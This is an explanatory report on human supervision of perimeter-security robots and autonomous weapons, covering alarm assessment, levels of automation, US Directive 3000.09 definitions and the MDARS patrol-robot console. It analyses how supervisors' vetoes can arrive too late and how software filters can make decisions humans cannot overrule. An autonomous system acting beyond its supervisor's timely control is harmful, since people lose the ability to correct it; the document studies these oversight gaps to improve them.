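# Human-on-the-Loop Supervision of Perimeter-Security Robots: Design Goals and How Supervisory Interfaces Are Evaluated

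## Guarding a site with robots and a remote supervisor

Perimeter-security robots are self-steering ground vehicles and drones that patrol the boundary of a depot, factory or military base and send video and alarms to a control room. There, one person, called the supervisor or operator, watches over several robots and steps in when one has a problem or finds something that needs human judgement. Engineers describe this person as "on the loop" because the robots act without waiting for approval, but the supervisor can stop them. Site owners like the arrangement because one person can cover far more ground than on foot. However, the supervisor must stay ready to respond to a rare incident through weeks of uneventful nights.

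### From alarm to response

Security engineers had a working theory of site protection before robots arrived. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a training course from a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, protection consists of detection, delay and response. Detection has several steps. A sensor reacts to something, the alarm reaches a control room, and a person assesses it, which means working out what set it off. The course's slogan is "Detection without assessment is not detection". The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, expresses the same idea as a product:

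P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(assessment)

Suppose a fence sensor reacts to nine climbers in ten, and the operator judges the resulting alarms correctly seven times in ten. The site then detects 63% of climbers. A perfect sensor would raise that only to 70%, so a site whose operator often misjudges alarms gains little from a better sensor.

Sensing, assessment and the guards' journey must also take less time in total than the intruder needs to get through the remaining barriers. If an alarm takes 5 seconds to reach the console, the operator needs 40 to judge it and the guards need 90 to arrive, the locks and walls still ahead of the intruder must hold for more than 135 seconds. *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), the US Department of Defense's design criteria for electronic security systems, explicitly counts delay only from detection, so barriers the intruder passed before then don't add to it.

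The remaining job is to record video. The video helps the operator assess an alarm, and it later serves as evidence against an intruder and of what the operator saw and did.

Fixed sensors, such as vibration cables on the fence, buried lines and microwave beams, do most of the continuous sensing. Each monitors one place, but its signal carries little information about what triggered it. A patrol robot is in effect a mobile camera. Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To* gives the maker's account of a typical product, a four-legged robot with thermal and optical cameras that follows programmed routes or goes to an alarm on demand, then recharges in an outdoor housing. Human analysts at a remote centre can intervene and direct the response. A drone does similar work from the air, usually arriving sooner but staying for less time.

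A robot can detect things it passes on patrol, and it can help assess an alarm when sent to the location. The second use fills a gap left by the two assessment methods that Sandia National Laboratories compares. Sending a guard to look is slow, puts the guard at risk and works only if alarms are rare. Looking through a fixed camera is nearly immediate but requires cameras and lighting in the right places. A robot takes longer than a fixed camera but puts nobody at risk. Guards or police still have to confront or detain people.

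Sites had remote supervisors before they had robots. According to *UFC 4-021-02*, US military installations most commonly have one alarm station, staffed around the clock, that serves every building. The Navy has moved alarm monitoring into regional dispatch centres.

### One night at a depot

Take an invented depot with vibration sensors on its fence, two wheeled robots, a drone and one supervisor several kilometres away.

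At ten in the evening the robots start their scheduled patrols. The software picks the speed, steers around a parked trailer and sends a robot to its charger when the battery runs low. The supervisor watches a map with moving icons, battery levels and small video windows, and rarely intervenes. Earlier in the day the same person chose the routes and the hours. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation does the moment-to-moment work. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of the supervisor's roles: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. At the depot, an example of learning is noticing that a route is muddy and changing it for the next day.

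At twenty to one, a robot sinks into that mud. Its wheels turn, but it doesn't move. The software tries twice to reverse, then stops the motors and messages the supervisor. This is supervision by exception, in which the system calls the person only for events it isn't allowed to handle alone. The supervisor opens the robot's camera feed, sees the rut and tries to back the robot out by remote control. When that fails, the supervisor asks for a mechanic in the morning and sends the drone to cover the unguarded stretch of fence.

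The arrangement depends on the software detecting its own problems. A robot with a fogged lens but working wheels may finish its patrol on time without sending any message. In its guidance on fixed sensors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls for an alarm zone under maintenance to stay visibly marked at the alarm station until the work ends. By the same logic, the supervisor's console should show which parts of the fence no robot can currently see.

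At a quarter past two, a sensor on the north fence detects vibration. The software sends the nearer robot, points its camera and labels a warm shape "animal". The supervisor looks at the clip, sees a fox, closes the alarm and logs it. This is a nuisance alarm, which is set off by something real but harmless. Wind flexing the fence or a maintenance crew that forgot to call ahead could also cause one. A false alarm occurs when there is nothing to detect, for example when water in a connector triggers the sensor though nothing has touched the fence. The supervisor would then see an empty scene.

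Published alarm rates do not always follow this distinction. *UFC 4-021-02* defines the two types separately, whereas the IAEA treats false alarms as nuisance alarms generated by the equipment itself. The remedies also differ. A failed connector needs replacing, but for foxes and wind the IAEA lists three options: remove the cause, make the sensor less sensitive, or filter the signal, for example by requiring two different sensors to trigger together. Reducing sensitivity or requiring two sensors to trigger makes the system more likely to miss a real climber.

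At half past three, a robot's thermal camera picks up an upright figure just outside the fence. The software labels it a person, stops the robot and brings the video to the front of the supervisor's screen. Sandia National Laboratories distinguish three levels of detail in such a picture: enough to show that something is there, enough to show what class of thing it is, and enough to show who it is. Even knowing who the person is would not tell the supervisor why they are there. The figure could be a driver who has arrived early or somebody walking a dog, so the supervisor checks the delivery list and speaks through the robot's loudspeaker. The figure then takes out bolt cutters. The supervisor calls the guards and keeps the robot in place with its camera on the fence, so that the guards know what to expect as they drive there.

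### Three decisions that people run together

That last episode involved three decisions: where the robot goes, whether the detected person counts as an intruder, and what happens to that person. The software made the first by itself. For the second, it supplied the label "person", and the supervisor judged whether that person was an intruder. The supervisor alone made the third, by calling the guards.

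A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Chen and colleagues reproduce the model's ten-step scale for decisions and actions. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 4 the computer suggests one option, at step 5 it acts if the person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At step 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at step 10 it ignores the person altogether. The depot's patrol driving is near step 7, its labelling of figures near step 4, and its response to people at step 1. Calling such a system "autonomous", or saying that a human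 controls it, is uninformative unless one specifies which decision is meant.

These boundaries are not strict in practice. A robot that drives up to a stranger in the dark is already acting on that person, even if its software classifies the manoeuvre as navigation. Filters cause a less visible problem. If the software discards every clip it labels "animal", the supervisor never sees a crawling person who was given that label and cannot overrule the decision. The filter may therefore make most of the decisions about who is an intruder, even if the site's operator has promised that a human will judge every case.

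Sandia National Laboratories asks designers to decide in advance who may start a response, such as the person assessing the alarm, a commanding officer or an outside organisation. A supervisor may therefore be the first to recognise an intruder but still need someone else's permission to act.

### What the job demands of the supervisor

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. The supervisor's workload is close to zero at ten in the evening, but it would be very high if the incidents with the mud, the fox and the bolt cutters all happened within the same two minutes. A console that works well enough in an average hour may fail during those two minutes.

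Situation awareness means knowing what is happening (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what is likely to happen next (projection). Chen and colleagues use this definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. People can manage perception but miss the other two. For example, a supervisor may see that an icon on the map has stopped moving without realising that the robot is stuck and the fence beside it has no cover, or working out that the other robot needs six minutes to get there.

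Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; too much is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Suppose the depot's software recognises foxes well on clear nights and badly in fog. A supervisor with calibrated trust accepts the label "animal" in clear weather and opens the video in fog. A supervisor who always accepts the label will eventually miss a crouching thief whom the software has labelled an animal, while one who never accepts it gets no benefit from the software.

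Chen and colleagues say that a supervisor should ideally intervene only when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the machine's. People find this rule hard to follow because they judge their own accuracy poorly. The rule is also incomplete for guarding because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Missing a thief is usually worse than sending guards out to a fox, so a supervisor may have good reason to check a label that is probably right.

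Alarms affect both an operator's workload and their trust in the system. In *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) modelled an alarm station as a queue, with alarms arriving at random and waiting for a free operator. Each alarm took 45 seconds to assess, so one operator working without pause could assess at most 1,920 a day. The model added a second for switching tasks and, at higher alarm rates, a delay of 10 or 20 seconds to represent lost trust. At the most sensitive setting, the hypothetical site's 272 sensors produced 2,720 alarms a day. A single operator could never clear the queue, and the modelled chance of interrupting an intruder fell to zero, but three operators could keep up. Bandlow and colleagues conclude that standard analyses are too optimistic because they assume an operator is free the moment an alarm sounds.

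On a quiet night, a person supervising a reliable machine has little to do, so attention fades and manual skills go unused. When an alarm comes, the supervisor has to work out what is happening from scratch and under time pressure. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and *The Impact of Type and Level of Automation on Situation Awareness* describes it for people who do other work while robots run by themselves. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, airline pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected changes in an automated system's mode. One proposed remedy, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines, is to stop short of full automation and keep the person involved in the task, but this gives up some of the labour savings expected from the robots.

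### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on such supervision comes from official definitions, design documents, mathematical models, laboratory experiments, simulations, field exercises, trials on working sites and reports on armed systems. These sources are suited to different questions. For example, a definition can establish that a supervisor must be able to stop a robot, but an experiment is needed to test whether a tired supervisor would do so in time.

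Bandlow and colleagues chose notional values for the delays in their model because they had no performance data from real alarm stations and found no published experiments close enough to the task. Their result depends on these assumptions. It is good evidence that queues matter, but a poor basis for deciding how many operators a particular depot should hire.

Experiments measure how people behave, but the results can change with the set-up. Chen and colleagues describe two simulations by the same research group, in which people supervised up to four unmanned aircraft. In the 2002 study, missions were more efficient when the automation asked for consent than when it acted unless overruled, which aviation researchers call "management by exception". In the 2004 study, asking for consent had no significant advantage, and participants hardly used the automated aid.

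Working sites have real weather and boredom, which simulators mostly lack. They also have very few intruders, and nobody can count the ones that no sensor or person noticed. A manufacturer's count of completed patrols therefore measures how much the robots are used, but is little evidence of how well they detect intruders. According to the IAEA, a sensor has no single probability of detection, despite what some manufacturers claim, because the figure changes with the installation, the weather and the age of the equipment. Each site has to find its own figure by testing periodically.

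## In, on and out of the loop: what the official definitions say

The best-known definitions of the loop come from the debate over armed robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much a person takes part in their actions. Human-in-the-loop weapons can choose targets and use force "only with a human command". Human-on-the-loop weapons do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input.

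These categories also fit milder actions, such as sounding a siren or following a stranger. In practice, they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. In the loop, the machine must wait for a person's approval, so it doesn't act. On the loop, the machine acts by itself unless the person watching stops it. Out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

### The Pentagon's terms

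The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, bases its definitions on who selects the target, meaning who identifies the person, object or group that the weapon will engage. It doesn't use the word "loop". An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

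Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the directive's first version with its own report and pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. Officials and campaigners can therefore mean different sets of machines by "autonomous weapons". A government's promise never to field weapons without supervision would still allow supervised weapons that choose their own targets.

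The semi-autonomous category is close to "in the loop", but only for the choice of target. After the operator chooses, the weapon may track the target, time the shot and steer itself in. Even a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will find only the chosen targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators were in the loop when they picked the final target groups on their screens, but a drone that lost its radio signal could continue, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself, with nobody able to intervene.

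The directive also limits what an operator can select at once. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. At a depot, "the three people now climbing the north fence" would be a specific group, but "anyone in the yard after ten" would be a class, so a supervisor who enters that rule at the start of a shift hasn't selected anybody.

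### What is exempt from senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

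Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that normally operates with a human on the loop may therefore need a human in the loop when it reaches those limits.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review, leaving them to the ordinary procurement rules:

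- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or staffed installations, against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

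The second exemption covers static defence of a base, including by a networked weapon elsewhere. It applies only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment such as an incoming rocket or drone. A supervised system that selects people approaching a fence therefore needs both senior approvals, even if an identical system that selects rockets doesn't. A truck with a driver inside is a less clear case, since the truck is equipment and the wording does not limit the exemption to empty vehicles.

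The directive requires a review, but Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the old directive, which stood for a decade, required a review but "didn't explain how to do the process", and that the 2023 version set out the procedure.

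The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, and its exemption for non-lethal force again applies only when the target is equipment. A military robot that autonomously used a non-lethal weapon on a trespasser would therefore need the same senior review as one that used a lethal weapon.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and binds only the US defence establishment. The depot's camera robots would fall outside it on both counts. Its definitions are still useful for describing the robots, but it does not require anyone to check that their supervisor can stop them in practice.

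### Forty seconds at a fence

In this invented example, a robot's camera detects a person 60 metres from a fence, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The person will reach the fence in 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 seconds, and at that moment the robot is due to drive up to them with its siren on. The person is a cleaner who has taken a wrong turn, so a supervisor who looks carefully will want to stop the robot.

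| Step | Duration | Elapsed time, quiet night | Elapsed time, busy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the console | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Supervisor finishes another alarm | 20 s | does not occur | 22 s |
| Supervisor notices the alert | 8 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Supervisor identifies the person | 15 s | 25 s | 45 s |
| Supervisor decides | 5 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Command reaches the robot | 1 s | 31 s | 51 s |
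| Margin before the person arrives at 40 s | | 9 s early | 11 s late |

The veto arrives 9 seconds before the deadline on the quiet night but 11 seconds after it on the busy night, when the robot has already confronted the cleaner. If the robot had needed approval to act, it would have stood still during the same delay.

With a thief, the outcomes are reversed. A robot on the loop arrives on time even if its supervisor is busy, while a robot waiting for approval does nothing as the thief reaches the fence. Choosing between the two arrangements therefore means choosing which mistake the site will make when nobody answers. A site might reasonably accept startling a cleaner with a siren, which does little harm, but would find it much harder to let a robot act without approval when the action could injure someone.

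The veto works only if

waiting time + 31 s < distance ÷ walking speed

With these numbers, the veto arrives in time only if the supervisor is busy for less than 9 seconds. A person running at 3 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, so the veto is 11 seconds late even on a quiet night. To allow for the 20-second wait on the busy night, the camera would have to detect a walker more than 76.5 metres away (51 × 1.5). Even an instant decision by the supervisor would save only 5 seconds, which is not enough on its own.

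A designer could also make the robot wait until the supervisor opens the alarm before starting a countdown to act. The supervisor would be in the loop until opening the alarm and on the loop afterwards, so the classification can depend on when the countdown starts.

### Cases that strain the categories

On the busy night, the robot's designers could still call it on the loop, because the console had a stop button and the supervisor was at the desk. In the cleaner's case, though, it was out of the loop. Human Rights Watch addresses this by counting a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a person is technically on the loop but supervises it so little that they are effectively out of it.

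Under the directive's definition, the operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is a time limit, but the definition describes what the designers intended to provide and gives no minimum number of seconds. Based on the queueing model by Bandlow and colleagues, a console that passes a test with one alarm at a time might fail with two. The category depends on the staffing and the number of alarms as well as on the robot, so it can change during a shift.

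Suppose a supervisor approves all 200 confrontations that the software proposes in a month, and only 4 of the 200 people are intruders. The arrangement is formally in the loop because a human commanded each action, but 196 people were confronted by mistake, as they would have been with no approver. The only difference is that the actions stop when the supervisor leaves the desk. A count of approvals cannot distinguish this supervisor from a careful one, so an evaluator would need to know how many of the wrong proposals the supervisor refused.

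Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate, and not simply default to the machine's judgement. They may have little time to do so. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the US military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer could hardly have examined them all properly, but twenty reviewers sharing the work would have had almost half an hour for each target, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the human check was real.

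A supervisor can also be on the loop for a robot's patrol and in the loop for its use of force. This arrangement is easy to classify if one names each decision, as Parasuraman and colleagues' scale already requires. Similarly, the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track, identify and prioritise possible targets by itself, provided that an operator keeps control over which ones it engages. But if the weapon also has an autonomous mode, it needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

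Software settings make this harder to judge from outside. According to Just Security, Altius drones, made by the defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to engage, which would put that person in the loop.

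The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do, so a capable drone under a restrictive policy fits both definitions if they are read literally. Under the rules for exemptions, the intended use decides the category, and commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside its permitted role without specific approval. This is workable inside an organisation that keeps good records, but an outside observer who sees only the drone cannot tell which category it is in.

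Libya provides a disputed example. A 2021 United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used there against convoys and retreating forces, with no data link between the drone and an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out such strikes.

### Judgement and control

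The directive's general standard is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. Many campaigners instead want "meaningful human control", which they intend as a stronger safeguard, but that term has no agreed definition either.

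One way to distinguish judgement from control is by when a person has to be involved. A depot manager might decide on Friday that the robots may confront anyone in the yard over the weekend. The manager has exercised judgement, perhaps sensibly, but nobody controls a particular confrontation at three on Sunday morning unless a supervisor is watching and has time to stop it.

A good argument for flexibility is that requiring a person to approve each interception could leave a base undefended when a salvo of rockets is seconds away. Advance judgement and a way to halt the system may then be the best that people can do. A man walking towards a fence usually leaves more time, so there is less reason to settle for judgement in advance. "Appropriate" is a weak standard because an organisation can call almost any level of involvement appropriate. "Meaningful control" is also vague, but it at least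 suggests something an evaluator can measure, which is how many wrong actions the supervisor stops in time.

US senators have tried to make the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the phrase into law and require human supervision, a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and adequate monitoring data for controllers. The military would also have to record how weapons selected their targets and maintain a repository of failures and near misses. Inspectors could check most of these requirements. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered final passage uncertain.

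By contrast, IANS reports that in September 2026 the US and Russian delegations to UN talks in Geneva removed from a draft framework a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. They also removed language requiring weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The remaining text still makes human control and judgement necessary for compliance with international law. The talks generally work by consensus, so a few military powers can block wording that most governments support. Governments were due to meet again in November to decide whether to start formal treaty negotiations.

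### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon had not released a revision by late September, according to IANS, and no public reports of one had appeared by 2 December. The 2023 definitions therefore remain the published ones.

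The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", and its definition of that term may influence the new text. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This resembles being on the loop, but it sets no time limit for the correction. A supervisor who called the robot back 11 seconds after it had confronted the cleaner would have taken corrective action. The directive's operator-supervised category is stricter, because the operator has to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs.

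The military had meanwhile revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon approved the revision in April without disclosing it publicly. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

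Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine if the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the official did not specify which decisions are "critical". The reply also seems at odds with a directive that has a category, and an exemption from senior review, for weapons that select and engage targets under supervision. Perhaps the official did not count older automatic defences as AI.

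The doctrine also describes "in the loop" loosely, by who *initiates* an action, whereas the usual definition is based on who must *approve* it. If software proposes an action and waits for a person to press a button, the software has arguably initiated it, yet the person is still in the loop. "Human monitoring" is just as ambiguous, because somebody can monitor a system without being able to stop it.

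Any new definitions would also depend on the people who apply them. Under the 2023 directive, reviewers must check that an AI weapon is consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of that strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, as Military Times reported. In February, the office responsible had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts.

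The Pentagon is still expanding its use of such weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports plans for a new headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, with initial operations by October 2027.

### The dispute over the definitions

*Defining Autonomy*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials apply the directive to the wrong object. They focus on the drone or missile that delivers the force, although the important choices increasingly happen in software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. The analysis proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

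A guarded site has the same problem on a smaller scale. If central software labels the figures and dispatches the robots, inspecting each robot separately will miss most of the decisions. The criticism is convincing on this point, but as CSIS acknowledges, the existing test already concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of. Stating that "weapon system" includes the controlling software could therefore fix much of the problem.

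The scope of the CSIS proposal is also unclear. Its definition covers agents that select *and* engage targets, but Bondar and Mande expect it to cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only sorts intelligence reports for a human analyst. If every such program needed senior review, reviewers would have much more work and might give less attention to weapons that act by themselves.

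Just Security argues for keeping the definitions but tightening them, especially the term "specific target group". Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, the operator's original selection barely limits what they attack, and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. The article also calls on the Pentagon to clarify how to classify "agentic warfare", a term for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

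The argument for continuity is mainly practical. Lawmakers, companies and allied governments already use the directive's terms in their arguments, and a shared vocabulary makes it easier to see what each side is agreeing to. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Both parties to such a contract need to know which weapons count as "fully autonomous".

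Even specialists apply the definition differently. Just Security describes the Russian V2U attack drone as a deployed autonomous weapon that can reportedly find, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. Clearer examples in the directive might show which facts matter, but a new definition wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what a particular drone can do.

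Neither proposal would set a minimum time for an operator to step in. This is a serious omission for a supervised robot at a fence, because a 20-second delay in the supervisor's response can make the veto useless. A better definition of "operator-supervised" would require the developer to state how long the operator has to intervene, and to show by testing that operators can do so in that time when several alarms arrive together.

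## What designers wanted: consoles that call the guard only for exceptions

The designers of the Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS), an early patrol-robot programme that the US Army and Navy began in 1989, wrote numerical limits into their requirements. The published limits cover alarms and lost robots, but set no minimum time for a guard to step in. Laird, Everett and colleagues write in *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot* that the programme's original purpose was to make a shrinking guard force more effective. The programme soon added stocktaking, in which passing robots read radio tags on crates of rifles and other valuable goods.

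MDARS had indoor robots for warehouses and a diesel-powered outdoor vehicle for storage yards, all run by one control system, the Multiple Resource Host Architecture (MRHA). Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues described MRHA in *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment* (1994) and said that saving manpower was a key part of the financial case. They wanted a system that "basically runs itself" until something unusual requires a person. Confusingly, the central program is called the Supervisor, and the person at the console is called the guard.

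### How an event reaches the guard

An idle robot goes on patrol without anyone telling it to. The Supervisor passes the robot to a route-planning program, which picks a random route from a network of prepared paths and sends it to the robot by radio. The robot stops at random points to look for intruders. When it reaches its destination, it reports that it is idle, and the Supervisor requests another route.

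Another program polls each robot for its position, heading and battery voltage instead of waiting for the robot to contact the console. If a robot fails to respond after several attempts, the program marks it as non-responsive, according to Laird and colleagues. This is sensible because a robot with a dead radio cannot report its own failure. But polling reveals only what the robot measures, so a fogged lens could still go unnoticed.

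Everett and colleagues call anything out of the ordinary an "event", such as an intrusion alarm, a lost robot, a failed self-test or a low battery. The Supervisor ranks the events and gives the most urgent one to the next free resource. Sometimes that resource is just the route planner. If a pallet blocks a path, the planner works out a detour, and the guard doesn't have to do anything. For events that need a person, the Supervisor automatically assigns an Operator Station, a screen from which the guard controls one robot.

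Cory, Everett and Heath Pastore's *Radar-Based Intruder Detection for a Robotic Security System* describes how the guard's console responds when the outdoor robot detects somebody. A synthesised voice announces the intruder's distance and direction, and how certain the detection is as a percentage. The robot's icon turns from green to red, and a red line on the map points from the robot towards the intruder. Live video appears beside the map. The camera follows the intruder automatically unless the guard takes over with a joystick. The guard can also listen and speak through the robot.

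From the Operator Station, the guard can also drive the robot, send it to a chosen place or leave it standing watch. When the guard releases it, the robot goes back to random patrols. The guard can take over a robot even when no event has occurred, for example to look at something suspicious on the video.

In this design, the guard is on the loop for patrolling but in the loop for the response to an intruder, because the guard decides whether to challenge the person or send a patrol.

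When the guard post was empty, the 1994 prototype's software could also telephone a designated person, who could dial in by modem and take control of the whole system. This person was on the loop only in a weak sense, because answering the phone and connecting by modem could easily take longer than the incident.

### One screen for the site and one for the robot

The guard therefore has two kinds of display. The Supervisor display shows every robot's position and status and lists events by priority. Its map automatically centres on the robot at the top of the list, and the guard can split the screen to see up to four maps. The Operator Station shows one robot in detail, with its video, diagnostics and controls.

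The split spares the guard from reading eight sets of diagnostics to find the one that matters. However, a guard who is steering one robot is not looking at the others. The software can interrupt with a more urgent event, but it cannot shorten the time the guard needs to finish with the first robot.

The prototype had one Operator Station for up to eight robots. If three robots raise alarms at once and each alarm takes 90 seconds of the guard's attention, the third alarm waits three minutes, however well the software ranks them. Adding Operator Stations shortens the wait only if there are more guards to staff them.

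Ranking also shifts the decision about what to handle first from the guard to whoever configured the software. According to Cory and colleagues, each site sets its own priorities. If intrusion alarms always come before lost robots, then on a site where foxes often set off intrusion alarms, a lost robot could wait all night, leaving its part of the yard unpatrolled. A designer could prevent this by raising an event's priority the longer it waits.

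Software on board each robot decides whether a movement is a real intruder, and the guard sees only what passes this filter. Everett and colleagues say that the Supervisor becomes involved only after the robot has detected *and* confirmed an intruder. They regard this as a key element of the design because it frees the central computer from assessing alarms. As with the depot's "animal" filter, though, the guard cannot overrule the software when it wrongly dismisses an intruder.

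### What the users asked for next

By 2003 the developers had changed the system in response to comments from users and testers. Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues explain in *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces* that a robot had originally been in one of three states: offline, under a guard's direct control or on random patrol. Users wanted to give orders to robots the way they did to human guards.

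The developers added "missions" and "duty rosters". A mission is a short script for one robot, such as an hour of random patrol followed by standing watch at a gate until midnight. A duty roster is a timetable that assigns such tasks to all the robots by day and hour. The guard can interrupt a mission by taking control of the robot, and the mission resumes when the guard gives up control.

Scripts are harder to write than they look, as an incident at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama shows. Guards there tried the indoor system in 1998, and some refused to run it. Laird and colleagues describe a warehouse with two robots that were meant to alternate, one patrolling while the other charged. If the patrolling robot had started without a full battery, it ran low early and went back to its charger, as it should. The system could not send the second robot out before its scheduled time, so both robots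 sat at their chargers while nobody patrolled the warehouse.

Neither robot was malfunctioning, so a list of robot faults would not have revealed the problem. The missing exception was "nobody is patrolling this area", which describes the site rather than either robot. The developers redesigned the scripts so that one script could command several robots, wait for one robot to finish before starting the next, and include instructions for a low battery.

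Users also wanted to see everything on one map. The developers fitted a guard truck with satellite positioning and a camera, so the dispatcher at the console could follow the patrol team as well as the robots. They connected fixed sensors too, so an alarm from a buried sensor could send a robot to look.

A robot entering a room with motion sensors sets them off, so the guard had to disarm them first. If the guard then forgot to rearm them, the room would be left without its fixed sensors. Carroll and colleagues describe the link between robots and fixed sensors as a demonstration of the concept. A finished product would presumably need to rearm the sensors itself or remind the guard to do so.

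The map could now show several intruders at once. The guard clicks on each and marks it as acknowledged, rejected or authorized. Carroll and colleagues do not define these marks, but they presumably mean that the guard has seen the alarm, dismissed it, or recognised somebody who is allowed to be there. The guard can also choose a primary intruder for the cameras to follow.

A site that kept these marks could use them for evaluation by counting how many alarms employees caused and how many the guards dismissed. The counts would be only as accurate as the guards' judgement, since an alarm caused by a real thief would count as harmless if a guard rejected it.

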